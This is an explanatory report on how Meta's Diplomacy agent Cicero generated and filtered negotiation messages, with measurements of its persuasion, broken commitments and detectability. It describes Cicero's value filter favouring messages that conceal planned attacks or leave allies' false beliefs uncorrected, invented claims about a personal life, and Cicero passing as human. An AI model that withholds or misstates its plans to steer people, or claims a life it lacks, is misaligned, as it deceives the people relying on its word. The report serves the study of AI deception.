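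When Cicero had no hostile plan, basing its messages on its plan could produce convincing reassurance. On the podcast No Priors, Noam Brown recalled a player who was nervous about Cicero's units near the border. Cicero replied with an empathetic message, giving its word that it was going in the other direction. Brown said that this was its plan and called the message "kind of scary" because it seemed so human. But the promise constrained Cicero only through the anchor policy's small influence on its moves.

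Hostile plans caused a different problem because the intent included any attack on the person Cicero was writing to, and the language model might reveal it. The training data had few good examples for such cases because people seldom announce their attacks. The team dealt with this partly through checks on finished messages. Goff told Vice that revealing an attack hardly mattered, and that Cicero did better even when it openly said it was attacking.

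### Choosing what to ask for

The other half of the intent is the recipient's action. Cicero chooses a move that is desirable for Cicero from those it rates as plausible for the recipient, rather than simply using its best guess of what the recipient will do.

A move is plausible if it passes two tests. First, the planner must predict that the recipient is at least a tenth as likely to make it as the most likely move. Second, the model that imitates human intents, which estimates what a person in Cicero's place would talk about, must give the move at least a tenth of the probability it gives its top move. Among the moves that pass both tests, Cicero chooses the one that gives Cicero the highest expected score, assuming Cicero carries out its own planned action. If no move passes, it uses the one people would be most likely to discuss.

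Suppose Cicero is playing Austria in the middle of a game and plans to attack Munich. Italy's army in Tyrolia could help, but it could also take Vienna, which is undefended. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Italian order | Probability in planner's prediction | Probability that a person would discuss it | Austria's expected score | Italy's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the attack on Munich | 25% | 45% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
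| Move west to Piedmont | 30% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hold in Tyrolia | 25% | 28% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Move to Vienna | 20% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The cutoffs are 3% for the planner's prediction and 4.5% for human conversation, so they exclude only the move to Vienna. Cicero then asks for support into Munich, which is its own best outcome and Italy's worst. If Italy refused and the planner's probability for the support fell below the cutoff, Cicero would next suggest moving to Piedmont, which is better for both players than holding in Tyrolia. The same rule can therefore produce either self-serving advice or a proposal that benefits both players.

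This is Cicero's main way of persuading other players. A proposed move needs only a tenth of the probability of the most likely one, so Cicero can ask for something the recipient probably wasn't going to do. The recipient's interests affect the choice only indirectly. The planner assumes that people prefer moves with higher expected scores, so a move that helps Italy is more likely to pass the first test.

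This protection can be weak. By a rough calculation, if the anchor policy rates two moves as equally likely, the worse one still passes the test unless it lowers the recipient's expected score by about 0.15, which is more than an average player's entire score. This calculation averages the planner's predictions over its six standard anchor strengths. The test is so lenient because the planner allows for some players who follow human habits and give little weight to their expected score. The second test may exclude some bad advice, but people give self-serving advice too, and the model imitates them.

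Reddit user ClayStep had seen Cicero give people good advice and asked whether the language model could also choose Cicero's own moves. The team, posting as MetaAI_Official, explained that the advice came from the planner, which had found moves that were good for the other player and supplied them as an intent. That is true of much of the advice, but the final choice among plausible moves depends on what is good for Cicero.

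The language model, not the planner, chooses the arguments. Bakhtin and colleagues write that intents gave Cicero little control over explaining its actions, asking questions and strategically revealing information, among other things. In a test game against one of the paper's authors, Cicero, playing France, wanted Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called these targets impossible, Cicero described a route for its fleets and predicted that Austria would collapse. Turkey agreed. The researchers present this as an example of changing someone's mind by proposing mutually beneficial moves. The moves in such a proposal can come from the planner, but the language model added the claim that Austria would collapse, and an intent can't show whether that claim is true.

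### What intents added to the messages

To measure the effect of intents, the team had two expert players rate messages for 126 situations from human games. The messages came from the full language model, one without intents, and one that saw only the conversation. The table also gives each model's *perplexity*, which measures how poorly it predicts real human messages, so lower is better.

| Model | Consistent with the position | Consistent with the plan | Particularly high quality | Perplexity |
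|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| With the position and past orders | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| With intents as well | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

Showing the model the board accounted for most of the improvement in how consistent messages were with the position. Intents mattered more for consistency with the plan, cutting the number of messages that failed this test from 21 to 9 out of 126. The rated messages had not been filtered.

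The experts had co-written the paper and chose situations they found interesting, but they didn't know which model had written which message. Their ratings are good evidence that intents steered the language model, but only weak evidence that Cicero was honest toward other players. The experts compared each message with Cicero's plan at that moment, so a promise it broke ten minutes later could still count as consistent.

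The team didn't test a version without intents against people. MetaAI_Official explained that such an agent would probably have frustrated the other players, making them unlikely to cooperate with it, and that they would quickly have recognized it as an AI.

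## What the message filters stop and what they let through

Cicero's language model wrote more than twice as many messages as Cicero sent. A series of automatic filters rejected the rest for being nonsensical, rude, inconsistent with Cicero's plan or bad for its expected score. One filter made Cicero more honest by removing messages that contradicted the plan, but another made it less honest because it tended to remove messages that revealed an attack.

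### Nonsense and forbidden words

Cicero sent an average of 128 messages per game, and Brown and colleagues feared that one absurd message could lose an ally's trust. In one game, Cicero played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. Cicero asked whether Italy could move an army to Venice, but later said it was "not a fan" of the move. The researcher protested that Cicero had suggested it.

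The team trained 16 classifiers to catch such mistakes by distinguishing real human messages from spoiled ones. They spoiled some messages by swapping place names, such as Picardy for Paris. For others, they hid half the words and had a model fill the gaps without information about the game. Some classifiers targeted known weaknesses of the language model, such as numbers, negations and explanations beginning with "because". Cicero discarded a message if any classifier scored it above that classifier's threshold. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of the messages they checked.

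Experts labeled 1,448 messages for tuning the nonsense classifiers and judged 348 of them to be nonsense. The classifiers caught 90.2% of the nonsense but flagged 63.2% of all the messages, so they discarded nearly two sensible messages for every nonsensical one. About 6% of the messages that passed were still nonsense, down from 24% before filtering. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in a separate set of 362 messages.

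Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Cicero, also studied the problem in *AUTOREPLY*. They had experienced players label messages from related dialogue agents playing against each other. A carefully tuned classifier caught 73% of the nonsense, but only a quarter of the messages it flagged were nonsense. In one example, Germany wrongly tells England that moving a fleet to the Helgoland Bight will help it take Belgium, which a novice might believe.

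The classifiers tested whether a message resembled what a person would write in that situation. A plausible lie would pass that test, so they would probably have let many lies through. Twelve of the 16 classifiers received the intent as input and might have caught a message that named the wrong move, but Brown and colleagues did not measure this separately.

Simpler rules blocked offensive words, verbatim repeats, runs of very short messages, email addresses and common names. Standard toxic-language detectors were unsuitable because "Let's attack France" is an ordinary message in Diplomacy. A list of about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", was used to catch messages that suggested Cicero was discussing something it had no information about. In a sample of 1,330 unfiltered messages from the first 15 league games, these simpler rules rejected 15.5%, mostly for being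 too short. The list of off-topic terms caught 0.8%.

It is unclear how much the nonsense classifiers helped Cicero win. In simulated games against six agents that imitated people, Cicero averaged 35.8% without them and 32.0% with them. The researchers explain that these opponents responded to the number of messages they received but hardly at all to the content, so the result is weak evidence about games against people.

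### Checking a message against the plan

Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* reported that early versions of Cicero were outright deceptive and that the researchers added filters to make it lie less. The only filter that comes close to that description compared each message with the action Cicero planned for the current turn.

The comparison used a model that predicts a player's orders from the board and the conversation. The model estimated the probability of Cicero's planned action with and without the new message, and Cicero discarded the message if adding it lowered the probability by more than 0.005. Suppose Cicero is playing Italy and plans to move from Tyrolia to Vienna. A message telling Austria that the army will stay in Tyrolia lowers the estimated probability of that move, so it should fail the check. A question about Germany's plans hardly changes the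 probability and should pass.

The team calibrated the check on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Annotators found 20 messages that contradicted the plan. The check caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected 24% of the other messages, so about one rejection in 20 was for a real contradiction. With so few examples, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. In the league games, the check rejected 18.8% of messages.

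A Diplomacy expert also reviewed the messages that the check removed from five self-play games. Most were not clear contradictions, though the expert thought the conversation was better without them. In this small sample, the expert found no blocked contradiction that would have helped Cicero.

The check did not cover the move Cicero proposed for the recipient, anything about later turns, or what other players would do. It also depended on how people behave after sending similar messages. If people often send a certain kind of reassurance just before an attack, it may barely lower the predicted probability of an attack, so a false one could pass. This is an inference from the design, and how much it matters depends on the training data.

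### How the value filter works

The filter that tended to hide attacks came from an early test. In a talk published as Stanford CS25's *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown showed a message that the bot, playing England, had written to France: "We have hostile intentions towards you. You must be wiped from the board." The language model had not been trained to keep a planned attack quiet. Brown said the team wanted the bot to send either nothing or something much blander, "not an outright lie necessarily".

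Their solution scored each message by its effect on the recipient's next move. The language model wrote eight candidates. For each one, the planner added the message to the conversation, predicted the recipient's moves again, and calculated

value of message *m* = sum over the recipient's actions *b* of *P*(*b* | conversation including *m*) × Cicero's expected score if it carries out its plan and the recipient plays *b*

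The calculation keeps Cicero's own action fixed and changes only the prediction of what the recipient will do, so a message is valuable if it makes the recipient more likely to do something that suits Cicero's plan.

The filter acted only when the highest and lowest message values differed by at least 0.007, about a twentieth of an average player's score, or by a factor of at least 1.1. The team chose these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15% of the time. When it did, it dropped the three messages with the lowest values, and Cicero picked at random from the other five.

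Suppose again that Cicero is playing Italy and plans to take Vienna, which Austria can defend by bringing its army back from Bohemia. In this invented example, Italy's expected score is 0.21 if Austria leaves Vienna empty and 0.13 if Austria defends it.

| Message to Austria | Number of candidates | Chance that Austria defends Vienna | Value to Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the attack on Vienna | 2 | 80% | 0.146 |
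| Hints that Italy may turn east | 1 | 50% | 0.170 |
| Asks what Germany is planning | 4 | 20% | 0.194 |
| Promises that the army will stay in Tyrolia | 1 | 10% | 0.202 |

The value filter removes the two announcements and the hint, the only messages that would have warned Austria. It would keep the false promise, which has the highest value. But the language model would rarely produce that promise, because it writes from the real plan, and the check against the plan might remove it. The two filters therefore favor messages that don't mention Vienna.

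When Cicero's plan is friendly, the same calculation can favor openness. If Italy is going to support Austria into Munich, Austria has to know this to order the matching attack, so a clear offer would have a higher value than a vague message. The filter selects information, true or false, by whether it helps or hurts Cicero's plan. Brown and colleagues describe the filter as a way to influence the recipient to Cicero's benefit.

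The value filter had limited influence on which message Cicero sent. When it applied, it removed three of the eight candidates, which raised the most valuable one's chance of being sent from one in eight to one in five. Cicero therefore did not simply send the most valuable message, although Meta AI's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people* describes the filters as maximizing value. If four or more of the eight candidates revealed an attack, at least one of them would pass the filter.

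This may explain an observation by Andrew Goff, the team's Diplomacy expert, who told Vice that Cicero did not volunteer information but usually answered specific questions honestly. After a direct question, most of the candidate messages would presumably be answers, and the value filter could remove only three of them.

In 62% of the comparisons where experts preferred one message to the other, they chose the one the filter had kept. This suggests that the filter made Cicero's messages strategically better, but the test didn't measure whether the messages gave recipients a more accurate idea of Cicero's plans.

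### Withholding and lying

Brown and colleagues justify the value filter by comparing Diplomacy with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who intends to play rock should not honestly say so. Withholding a plan is different from lying, which means saying something one believes is false in order to be believed. A player who keeps quiet leaves others to draw their own conclusions.

The comparison with rock-paper-scissors works well for two players who are openly at war. Neither expects the other to announce an attack, so silence doesn't mislead anyone. It works less well for allies, because rock-paper-scissors players never cooperate and have no reason to rely on each other. In Diplomacy, Austria may have sent its army away from Vienna because Italy promised to leave the city alone. If Italy then decides to attack and says nothing, Austria continues to rely on that promise.

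The team had a practical reason for ruling out false intents while still allowing Cicero to withhold plans. In the Stanford talk, Brown explained that the best players lie occasionally, when the gain is worth the damaged relationship. Cicero couldn't make that judgment because its value function did not take the dialogue as input, so the team always gave the language model its real plan. Adam Lerer, another of Cicero's makers, similarly wrote in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that the team "abandoned" deception because Cicero was not good at working out how much a particular lie would hurt later cooperation.

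Cicero was just as poor at judging the long-term harm of silence. The value filter counted what Italy would gain if Austria left Vienna empty, but not any extra resentment Austria would feel because its ally had kept the attack secret. If withholding information damages trust almost as much as lying does, the filter would have favored withholding too often.

The value filter also doesn't require an explicit representation of what Austria believes. It predicts orders, so a message that leaves Austria with a false belief scores well if that belief would lead Austria to give the orders Cicero needs. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, AI researchers who were not involved in the project, noted that Cicero succeeded without forming thoughts about other players' mental states, such as what France thinks Germany will do.

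Other researchers have since used Cicero's value function to protect the recipient instead. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a system that extracts the proposed moves from a message and uses the value function to assess whether the offer is too good to be true. A classifier trained on these values and the text of the messages detected human lies more accurately than a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama 3.

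### When messages contradict the plan

The value filter is only one way a player could end up with a false belief after talking to Cicero. More simply, the language model could write something that contradicted the plan, and the filters could miss it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this happened occasionally in the league games, but give no rate. In the calibration set, the check would have left seven contradictions among about 760 remaining messages. The same rate in the league would mean roughly one per game, though this is a crude estimate because the calibration messages came from an early version of Cicero.

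This kind of mistake doesn't require a plan to deceive. The planner supplied the right action, but the language model wrote a message that didn't match it. The value filter might still have made a mistake that helped Cicero more likely to get through than one that hurt it, as with the false promise in the example. The documents show that both filters existed, but nobody has reported how often they interacted in this way.

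### When the plan changes after the message

Cicero could also make a promise that matched its plan and then change the plan, because it replanned whenever it sent or received a message. In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, but then moves to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. They count this as deception even if Germany meant what it said, because England may have acted on the agreement.

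Suppose Cicero, playing Germany, honestly promises Austria that it will stay in Tyrolia, then switches to attacking Vienna. A message admitting the change would prompt Austria to defend Vienna, so it would have a low value and the filter would tend to remove it. The filter therefore favors leaving Austria's false belief uncorrected because that belief is useful to Cicero. This follows from the documented design, although Brown and colleagues do not report how often the filter removed such a correction.

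This filter is the closest that Cicero's design comes to deliberate deception about its moves. It compares the consequences of telling Austria about those moves with the consequences of not telling it, and favors the messages that work out better for Cicero. However, it never compares ways of creating the false belief, and the planner doesn't choose promises on the basis that Cicero will be able to break them later.

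The blogger Gwern suggests in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that something similar could still emerge over several turns. Cicero might favor one honest plan over another because that plan tends to lead to a position where it would benefit from betraying an ally. The value function estimates a position's long-term worth, which includes future opportunities to attack a neighbor. A friendly move could therefore score well partly because it brings Cicero's army next to an ally's undefended center. Gwern concludes that honesty is a property of a whole system and that honest parts can still combine to produce deceptive behavior. The mechanism is plausible, but Gwern offers it as speculation, and it would be hard to tell from ordinary opportunism in a game transcript.

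### When separate conversations diverge

In the league, Cicero used separate machines for its conversations, which Brown and colleagues call "recipient sub-agents". This created another opportunity for error, because a sub-agent could reuse its existing intent for several outgoing messages if no new message arrived.

Besides sending slightly outdated messages, the sub-agents may have disagreed about the current plan. They worked independently, and planning involves random sampling, so two of them could choose different actions when the options were close in value. Cicero could then have told Germany one thing and Austria another, with each message matching the plan of the sub-agent that wrote it.

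The documents show that the machines worked independently and that messages could be stale, but conflicting plans are an inference. Neither problem requires a plan to deceive, since Cicero could send two conflicting messages without any part of it detecting the conflict. But to a player who compared notes with an ally afterward, the result could look just like a human player making incompatible promises.

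### Subjects the plan does not cover

The link between plan and message was weakest for subjects outside the current turn. The imitation model filled in later turns only up to the next turn in which units move. The team trained it on labels showing what people would do if they carried out what they had just discussed, so it probably learned what people say they will do next more than what they actually do. If players often promise help and then fail to provide it, the model would still predict that they provide it.

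Suppose Cicero promises Italy help against Turkey next spring. The check against the plan does not test this promise, but the value filter scores it by its effect on what Italy will do this turn. If the promise makes Italy more cooperative, the promise will score well, whether or not Cicero is likely to keep it.

Alliances raise the same difficulty because an intent is a list of orders, and "let's work together" doesn't correspond to any particular order. Wongkamjan and colleagues had this problem when they tried to detect broken commitments automatically. In one of their games, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero, which was playing Turkey, by agreeing to an alliance. Their detector missed the deception because Italy hadn't promised a specific move. Cicero's check against its own plan would presumably have missed such a general promise too.

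Cicero could also make false claims about third parties, such as a warning to Italy that France was about to attack. Some nonsense classifiers could have caught a claim that was impossible on the board, but they could not check what France had said privately to another player. If the warning made Italy more likely to help Cicero, the value filter would favor it.

Cicero could create these false beliefs without planning to deceive. Its language model could produce an empty promise or a false rumor by imitating people who wrote such messages in similar situations. The value filter then selected among these messages for their effect on the recipient. That selection was weak, but little counteracted it because no filter systematically checked whether claims about anything beyond the current turn's moves were true. This is an inference from how the filters fit together, and the published tests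 do not show how many false promises or rumors the filters let through.

Jonathan May, who worked on the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, went further in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). He called Cicero's conversation during a game "garbage" that repeated what Diplomacy players had said before and did not reflect what it was doing. His criticism seems too strong for messages about the current turn, since experts in Meta's own test found 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. It better fits messages about alliances and later years, where the language model had much less information to guide it.

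### Claims about a life outside the game

Online Diplomacy players chat about their families, their internet connections and earlier games. The language model learned to do the same, although Cicero had no family and no information about earlier games. The list of about 100 forbidden terms was meant to stop this, but it could only catch the terms on it. In the games that Shi and colleagues examined, one of the related agents apologized and falsely claimed that "the webpage keeps sending duplicate messages". Park and colleagues cite a league game in which Cicero claimed to have a girlfriend.

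Cicero could make such a claim without planning to. Its intents contained only orders for armies and fleets, so the planner could not have produced the invented personal life. The value filter might have favored a friendly excuse that kept an ally on good terms, but the documents don't show that it did.

The researchers did, however, intend other players to keep assuming that Cicero was human. Brown and colleagues write that they withheld its identity partly to test whether it could pass as a person, and partly because players who knew might have treated it differently. They told the participants after the experiment. A made-up detail about Cicero's life therefore supported a false belief that the researchers had deliberately left in place, even though they had tried to block such details.

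## Playing strength, persuasion and broken promises as measured

Meta measured how well Cicero played, but not how often it kept its promises or changed another player's mind. Wongkamjan and colleagues produced the first figures on both in 2024, from games they ran themselves. Their results are reasonably consistent with Meta's, although several of the best-known figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

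### The league scores

Cicero played in a "blitz" league, where five-minute negotiations keep a whole game under two hours. It faced 82 different people over 40 games. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%.

The 12.4% follows from the 25.8%. Since the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, the other six players must have averaged

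(100% − 25.8%) / 6 = 12.4%

By the same arithmetic, any player who averages more than 25% has more than double the average of the other six. Cicero's score was about 1.8 times the average for all seven seats, which is 14.3%.

Forty games is a small sample when a single score can range from 0 to 100%. The researchers give no margin of error for the league, but the average over 280 of their simulated games had a margin of about 1.7 points. If league games varied as much, the margin for 40 games would be about 4.5 points. Cicero was therefore very probably better than the average participant, but its score could easily have been somewhat less than double the average rather than more.

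Cicero ranked 10th of 83 players overall. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, and one good game is enough for a high average. Cicero came fourth among the 46 players with more than one game, which is the source of the "top 10%" figure. Among the 19 with at least five games, it came second to someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Eleven games are too few to show that this person was the stronger player. Fourteen people scored nothing, 13 of them in their only game.

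The league also held an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, and Cicero won it. Participants could play up to six games and the organizers ranked them on their best three. This rule favors those who play more often, and only six of the 21 played five or more games.

### What a five-minute game rewards

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that the format gave Cicero large advantages. Five-minute negotiations give people very little time to think but barely hinder the machine, so he expected Cicero to do worse relative to people if negotiations were longer. He also thought Cicero benefited from secrecy, because opponents would feel freer to betray it if they knew that it goes back to pursuing its own interests after a betrayal.

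Bakhtin and colleagues concede that players negotiate in more detail when they have more time, which would be a harder test, and they suspect that time pressure made Cicero's mistakes less conspicuous. The fixed end in 1908 probably helped Cicero too, because its failure to account for the long-term effects of its messages matters less in a short game.

No-press Diplomacy provides some evidence on the other side. The tournament that Diplodocus won had no fixed end date, and its players knew that each game included a bot. This suggests that Meta's planning methods did not depend on secrecy or on an early finish. It is not evidence about negotiation, since the players could not talk.

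### How much the talk was worth

A high score in the league could come from good moves, good messages or both. To separate the two, Meta ran simulated games with parts of Cicero removed, a method called *ablation*. One seat held the version under test and the other six held copies of another agent. Each matchup ran for 280 games, 40 for each power. In most matchups, the six opponents were imitation agents, which copy the moves and conversation of highly rated human players without planning.

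| Agent in the single seat | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero messaging as often as in the league | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
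| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent sending no messages | 1.1% | – |

Against imitation agents, Cicero scores 32.0% when it sends messages and 13.7% when it sends none. Bakhtin and colleagues warn against concluding that talk accounts for more than half of its score because, as in the test without nonsense filters, these opponents responded to the number of messages and not to their content. They had learned that people who are cooperating send each other many friendly messages, so they cooperated when they received many messages.

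This also explains why Cicero did better without intents. That version ran without filters, so more of its messages got through. The league settings also led to about four times as many messages, which raised the score to 50.4%. The result is not evidence that intents were useless with people, who do read the messages they receive.

The games against copies of Cicero are more informative because sending more messages made little difference in them. A version that could neither send nor read messages scored 10.5%, with a margin of about one point, instead of 14.3%, so talking helped even among strong players. Replacing the value function with one learned only from human games lowered the score more, by about six points. Judging positions well therefore mattered more than being able to negotiate when the opponents were competent, though a copy of Cicero may respond to persuasion differently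 from a person.

Meta also had some evidence from the league. Bakhtin and colleagues counted how often a player's unit supported another player's move, or received such support, and the supported move took place. This happened 2.6 times per game for Cicero and 3.5 times for the human players in the same games. They then had Cicero generate orders at the start of each turn, before that turn's conversation, and compared those with what the other players went on to do. These orders would have led to 2.1 such supported moves per game, and the orders of Diplodocus, which ignores all messages, to 1.6.

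Conversation helped Cicero coordinate with people, adding about one successful support every two games, but Cicero still coordinated with them less than they did with one another. The comparison may understate the effect, because the orders from the start of a turn could already reflect conversations from earlier turns.

### The 180 games between versions of Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues approached the same question by having Cicero play itself. In each of 180 games, three randomly chosen players could communicate and the other four could not. In a third of the games, the three sent ordinary English. In another third, only messages about game actions went through. In the rest, each message was drawn at random from an old game, matched by sender, recipient and year, so it looked like Diplomacy talk but was usually unrelated to the position.

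They then estimated how a player's final number of supply centers depended on the form of communication and the power played. Playing France instead of Russia, the median power, added 2.8 centers (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best form of communication, messages restricted to game actions, added 0.2 centers compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). The ratio of these estimates gives the paper's finding that the choice of power mattered 14 times as much as the form of communication.

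The ratio is uncertain because its denominator, the gain from communication, could be zero. At the top of the interval, communication would add 0.9 centers and the ratio would be about three. That gain would be sizable, since the average player holds just under five centers. The study did not detect an effect of meaningful messages, but it could have missed one as large as the effect in Meta's simulations. Losing all communication in those simulations lowered the score by about a quarter, which corresponds very roughly to 0.7 centers because scores depend on the squares of center counts.

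*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which tests general-purpose language models in the game, cites this work as showing that Cicero's success came mainly from strategy. That seems right about where most of its strength lay. Jonathan May, one of the study's authors, told USC Viterbi that Cicero is good because it has seen a lot of Diplomacy and "knows what moves to make". Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gives more credit to its communication. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he describes Cicero exploiting features of the communication phase, but this is an expert's impression of the games, without a measurement to support it.

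Without full games between people and a Cicero that cannot talk, or can talk only about moves, nobody knows how much of its 25.8% average score Cicero would have kept in silence. People might have stopped cooperating with a player who never answered. A series of such games would settle the question, and Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten in which Cicero could talk only about moves.

### Twenty-four games with people who knew

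The same researchers ran 24 games between Cicero and people recruited from Diplomacy forums, whom they paid at least $70 per game. Each game had two to four human players, and Cicero filled the other seats. Games usually ran for 14 movement turns of ten minutes each, twice the league's turn length. Unlike Meta, the researchers told everyone beforehand that a computer was playing.

The researchers also collected information that Meta had not. Before each negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning. They marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, marked every message they received as true or a lie, and guessed which of their opponents were machines. The researchers logged the intents that Cicero's planner supplied.

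Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. In that case, it would have had only about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. This is good evidence that Cicero was stronger than these players, though its advantage was much smaller than a record of 20 wins to 4 suggests.

The gap between Cicero and people also depended on which power they played. As Austria, Cicero ended with an average of 7.9 centers and people with 1.0, and the difference was nearly as large for Turkey. For Italy, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people can keep up with Cicero when playing powers that need careful coordination. These comparisons are tentative because the 69 human seats were spread over seven powers, with only five for England.

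These games partly test Mowshowitz's prediction. Cicero won despite longer negotiation and disclosure. But people were outnumbered at every table except those with four humans. In about half of the 42 responses to a survey after the games, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for plans with other players in general. People who couldn't ally with the AIs had few other potential allies, which would lower human scores even if each copy of Cicero were no stronger than in the league.

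The table gives the main results on communication. The rates in its last row differ from the published ones, for a reason given below.

| | Cicero to people | People to people | People to Cicero | Cicero to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 2,276 | 5,151 | 13,319 |
| Messages with a detected broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.57% |
| Persuasion attempts that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% | 8.6% | 7.0% |
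| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% | – | – |
| Messages the sender marked as a lie | – | 2.0% | 5.3% | – |

### Whether players recognized the bot

Bakhtin and colleagues found no message sent during the league games that suggested a player thought they were playing an AI. One player did voice a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts in a chat after a game. Nobody asked the players during the games, and anyone with doubts had little reason to share them with an opponent. Still, Cicero got through 40 games without anyone exposing it.

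Meta's worry that people would treat a known bot differently had some basis. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players told the researchers that they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it, though they often failed.

In the 24 later games, people tried to identify which opponents were Cicero. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored their guesses with the *F-score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a person's Cicero guesses that were correct with the share of Ciceros that person found. The average was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end, with 0.77 for people in their first game against Cicero. The researchers conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know such agents may be present.

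This conclusion is too strong for the figures. In a game with three people, each faced two people and four copies of Cicero. Someone who called every opponent a machine would be right four times out of six and would find all four Ciceros, for an F-score of 0.80. The final average is no better. The rise during the game shows that players changed their guesses, but they may partly have learned that most seats belonged to machines, but not which ones. In the survey, only 29% of responses agreed that the player could identify all the AIs.

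### Persuasion

The study defines persuasion by comparing a suggestion with the recipient's orders. A suggestion succeeds if

- the suggested move is among the recipient's final orders, and
- it was not in the recipient's plan before the negotiation.

If Germany plans to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany. People and Cicero both tried to persuade another player in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded with other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero succeeded with people in 10.9%.

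By this measure Cicero was about half as persuasive per attempt. The detector behind the measure did fairly well in a check against expert readers, where 81% of the cases it flagged were real and it found 72% of the real ones. It is less clear why Cicero did worse. Its messages may have been less convincing, as Wongkamjan and colleagues believe. But the human players knew that a machine was playing and were trying to spot it, so some may have turned down requests because they seemed to come from Cicero. The league's players had no such warning, but nobody measured persuasion there.

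The definition of persuasion may also miss some of Cicero's influence. Cicero asks only for plausible moves, so the recipient would already be planning some of them, and encouraging someone to carry out a plan they already have doesn't count as persuasion. Cicero also wrote roughly twice as many messages per seat as a person did, about 205 against 107, so its lower success rate did not mean that it changed people's moves half as often over a whole game.

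People persuaded Cicero only 8.6% of the time. This fits with how little weight its planner gives to conversation when choosing Cicero's own move.

### Broken commitments

In this study, a player breaks a commitment when their final orders do not include a move they promised in a message. Agreeing to someone else's proposal counts as a promise. To find promises, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into abstract meaning representation, the formal notation mentioned earlier. The program scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human annotators, up from 22.8 before training on Diplomacy messages.

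The detector found broken commitments in 53 of the 6,960 messages Cicero sent to people (0.76%) and in 35 of the 2,276 messages between people (1.5%). This is the best available evidence that Cicero broke commitments less often than people do, but it has several limitations.

The detector makes many errors. Experts read 4,792 messages and found 28 that they considered lies. The detector flagged 39 messages, 20 of them among those 28. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that were right, was therefore 20/39, or 0.51, and its *recall*, the share of real cases that it found, was 20/28, or 0.71. One can correct a count for both errors:

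estimated real cases = detected cases × precision / recall = detected cases × 0.72

This lowers Cicero's rate with people to about 0.55% and the rate between people to about 1.1%. The ratio stays the same only if the detector errs equally often on both kinds of message. If ordinary human phrasing caused many more false alarms than Cicero's, much of the difference could disappear. The researchers report a single precision for all messages, and 39 flagged cases would be too few to split between the two kinds.

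Some of the errors come from the translation. In one exchange, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if it lost Serbia. The program translated this as a promise to move to Serbia and recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not move there. Short replies such as "Sure" also caused false alarms, because the program sometimes invented a move that the player had supposedly agreed to.

The detector looks back only one message, so it misses promises that two players work out over a long conversation. In one game, France and Germany discussed keeping units out of their border regions, including the Ruhr, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr. The detector also misses promises of friendship or alliance that don't specify a move.

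A change of plan counts as a broken commitment whatever the reason. In one case, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear, and France agreed and marked its own message as true, but then moved there. In another, England truthfully wrote that its army in London would hold, then sent it to Edinburgh. Cicero constantly replans, so it could easily break commitments this way too. The rate therefore measures how reliable a player's word was, which matters to an ally, but not whether the player meant to mislead anyone.

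The comparison also depends on the denominator. Across all recipients, the detector found 130 broken commitments by Cicero in 99 seats and 98 by people in 69 seats, which is nearly the same rate per seat (1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people). Cicero's rate per message is lower largely because it wrote many more messages. About half of the human messages that the researchers annotated to train their program contained no move, and the share may differ for Cicero. A rate per promise would therefore be fairer than either figure, but the study doesn't report one.

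### Lies, as players saw them

People took 14.4% of Cicero's messages for lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These figures seem to conflict with the result on broken commitments, but they are poor evidence that Cicero lied more than people did, because the players were very bad at spotting lies.

The messages between people show how well recipients could spot lies, because senders had marked their own. Senders marked 45 of 2,276 messages as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were in both groups. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. The 14.4% figure therefore shows mainly that people distrusted Cicero. They may have noticed odd or inconsistent messages, or suspected that it was a machine.

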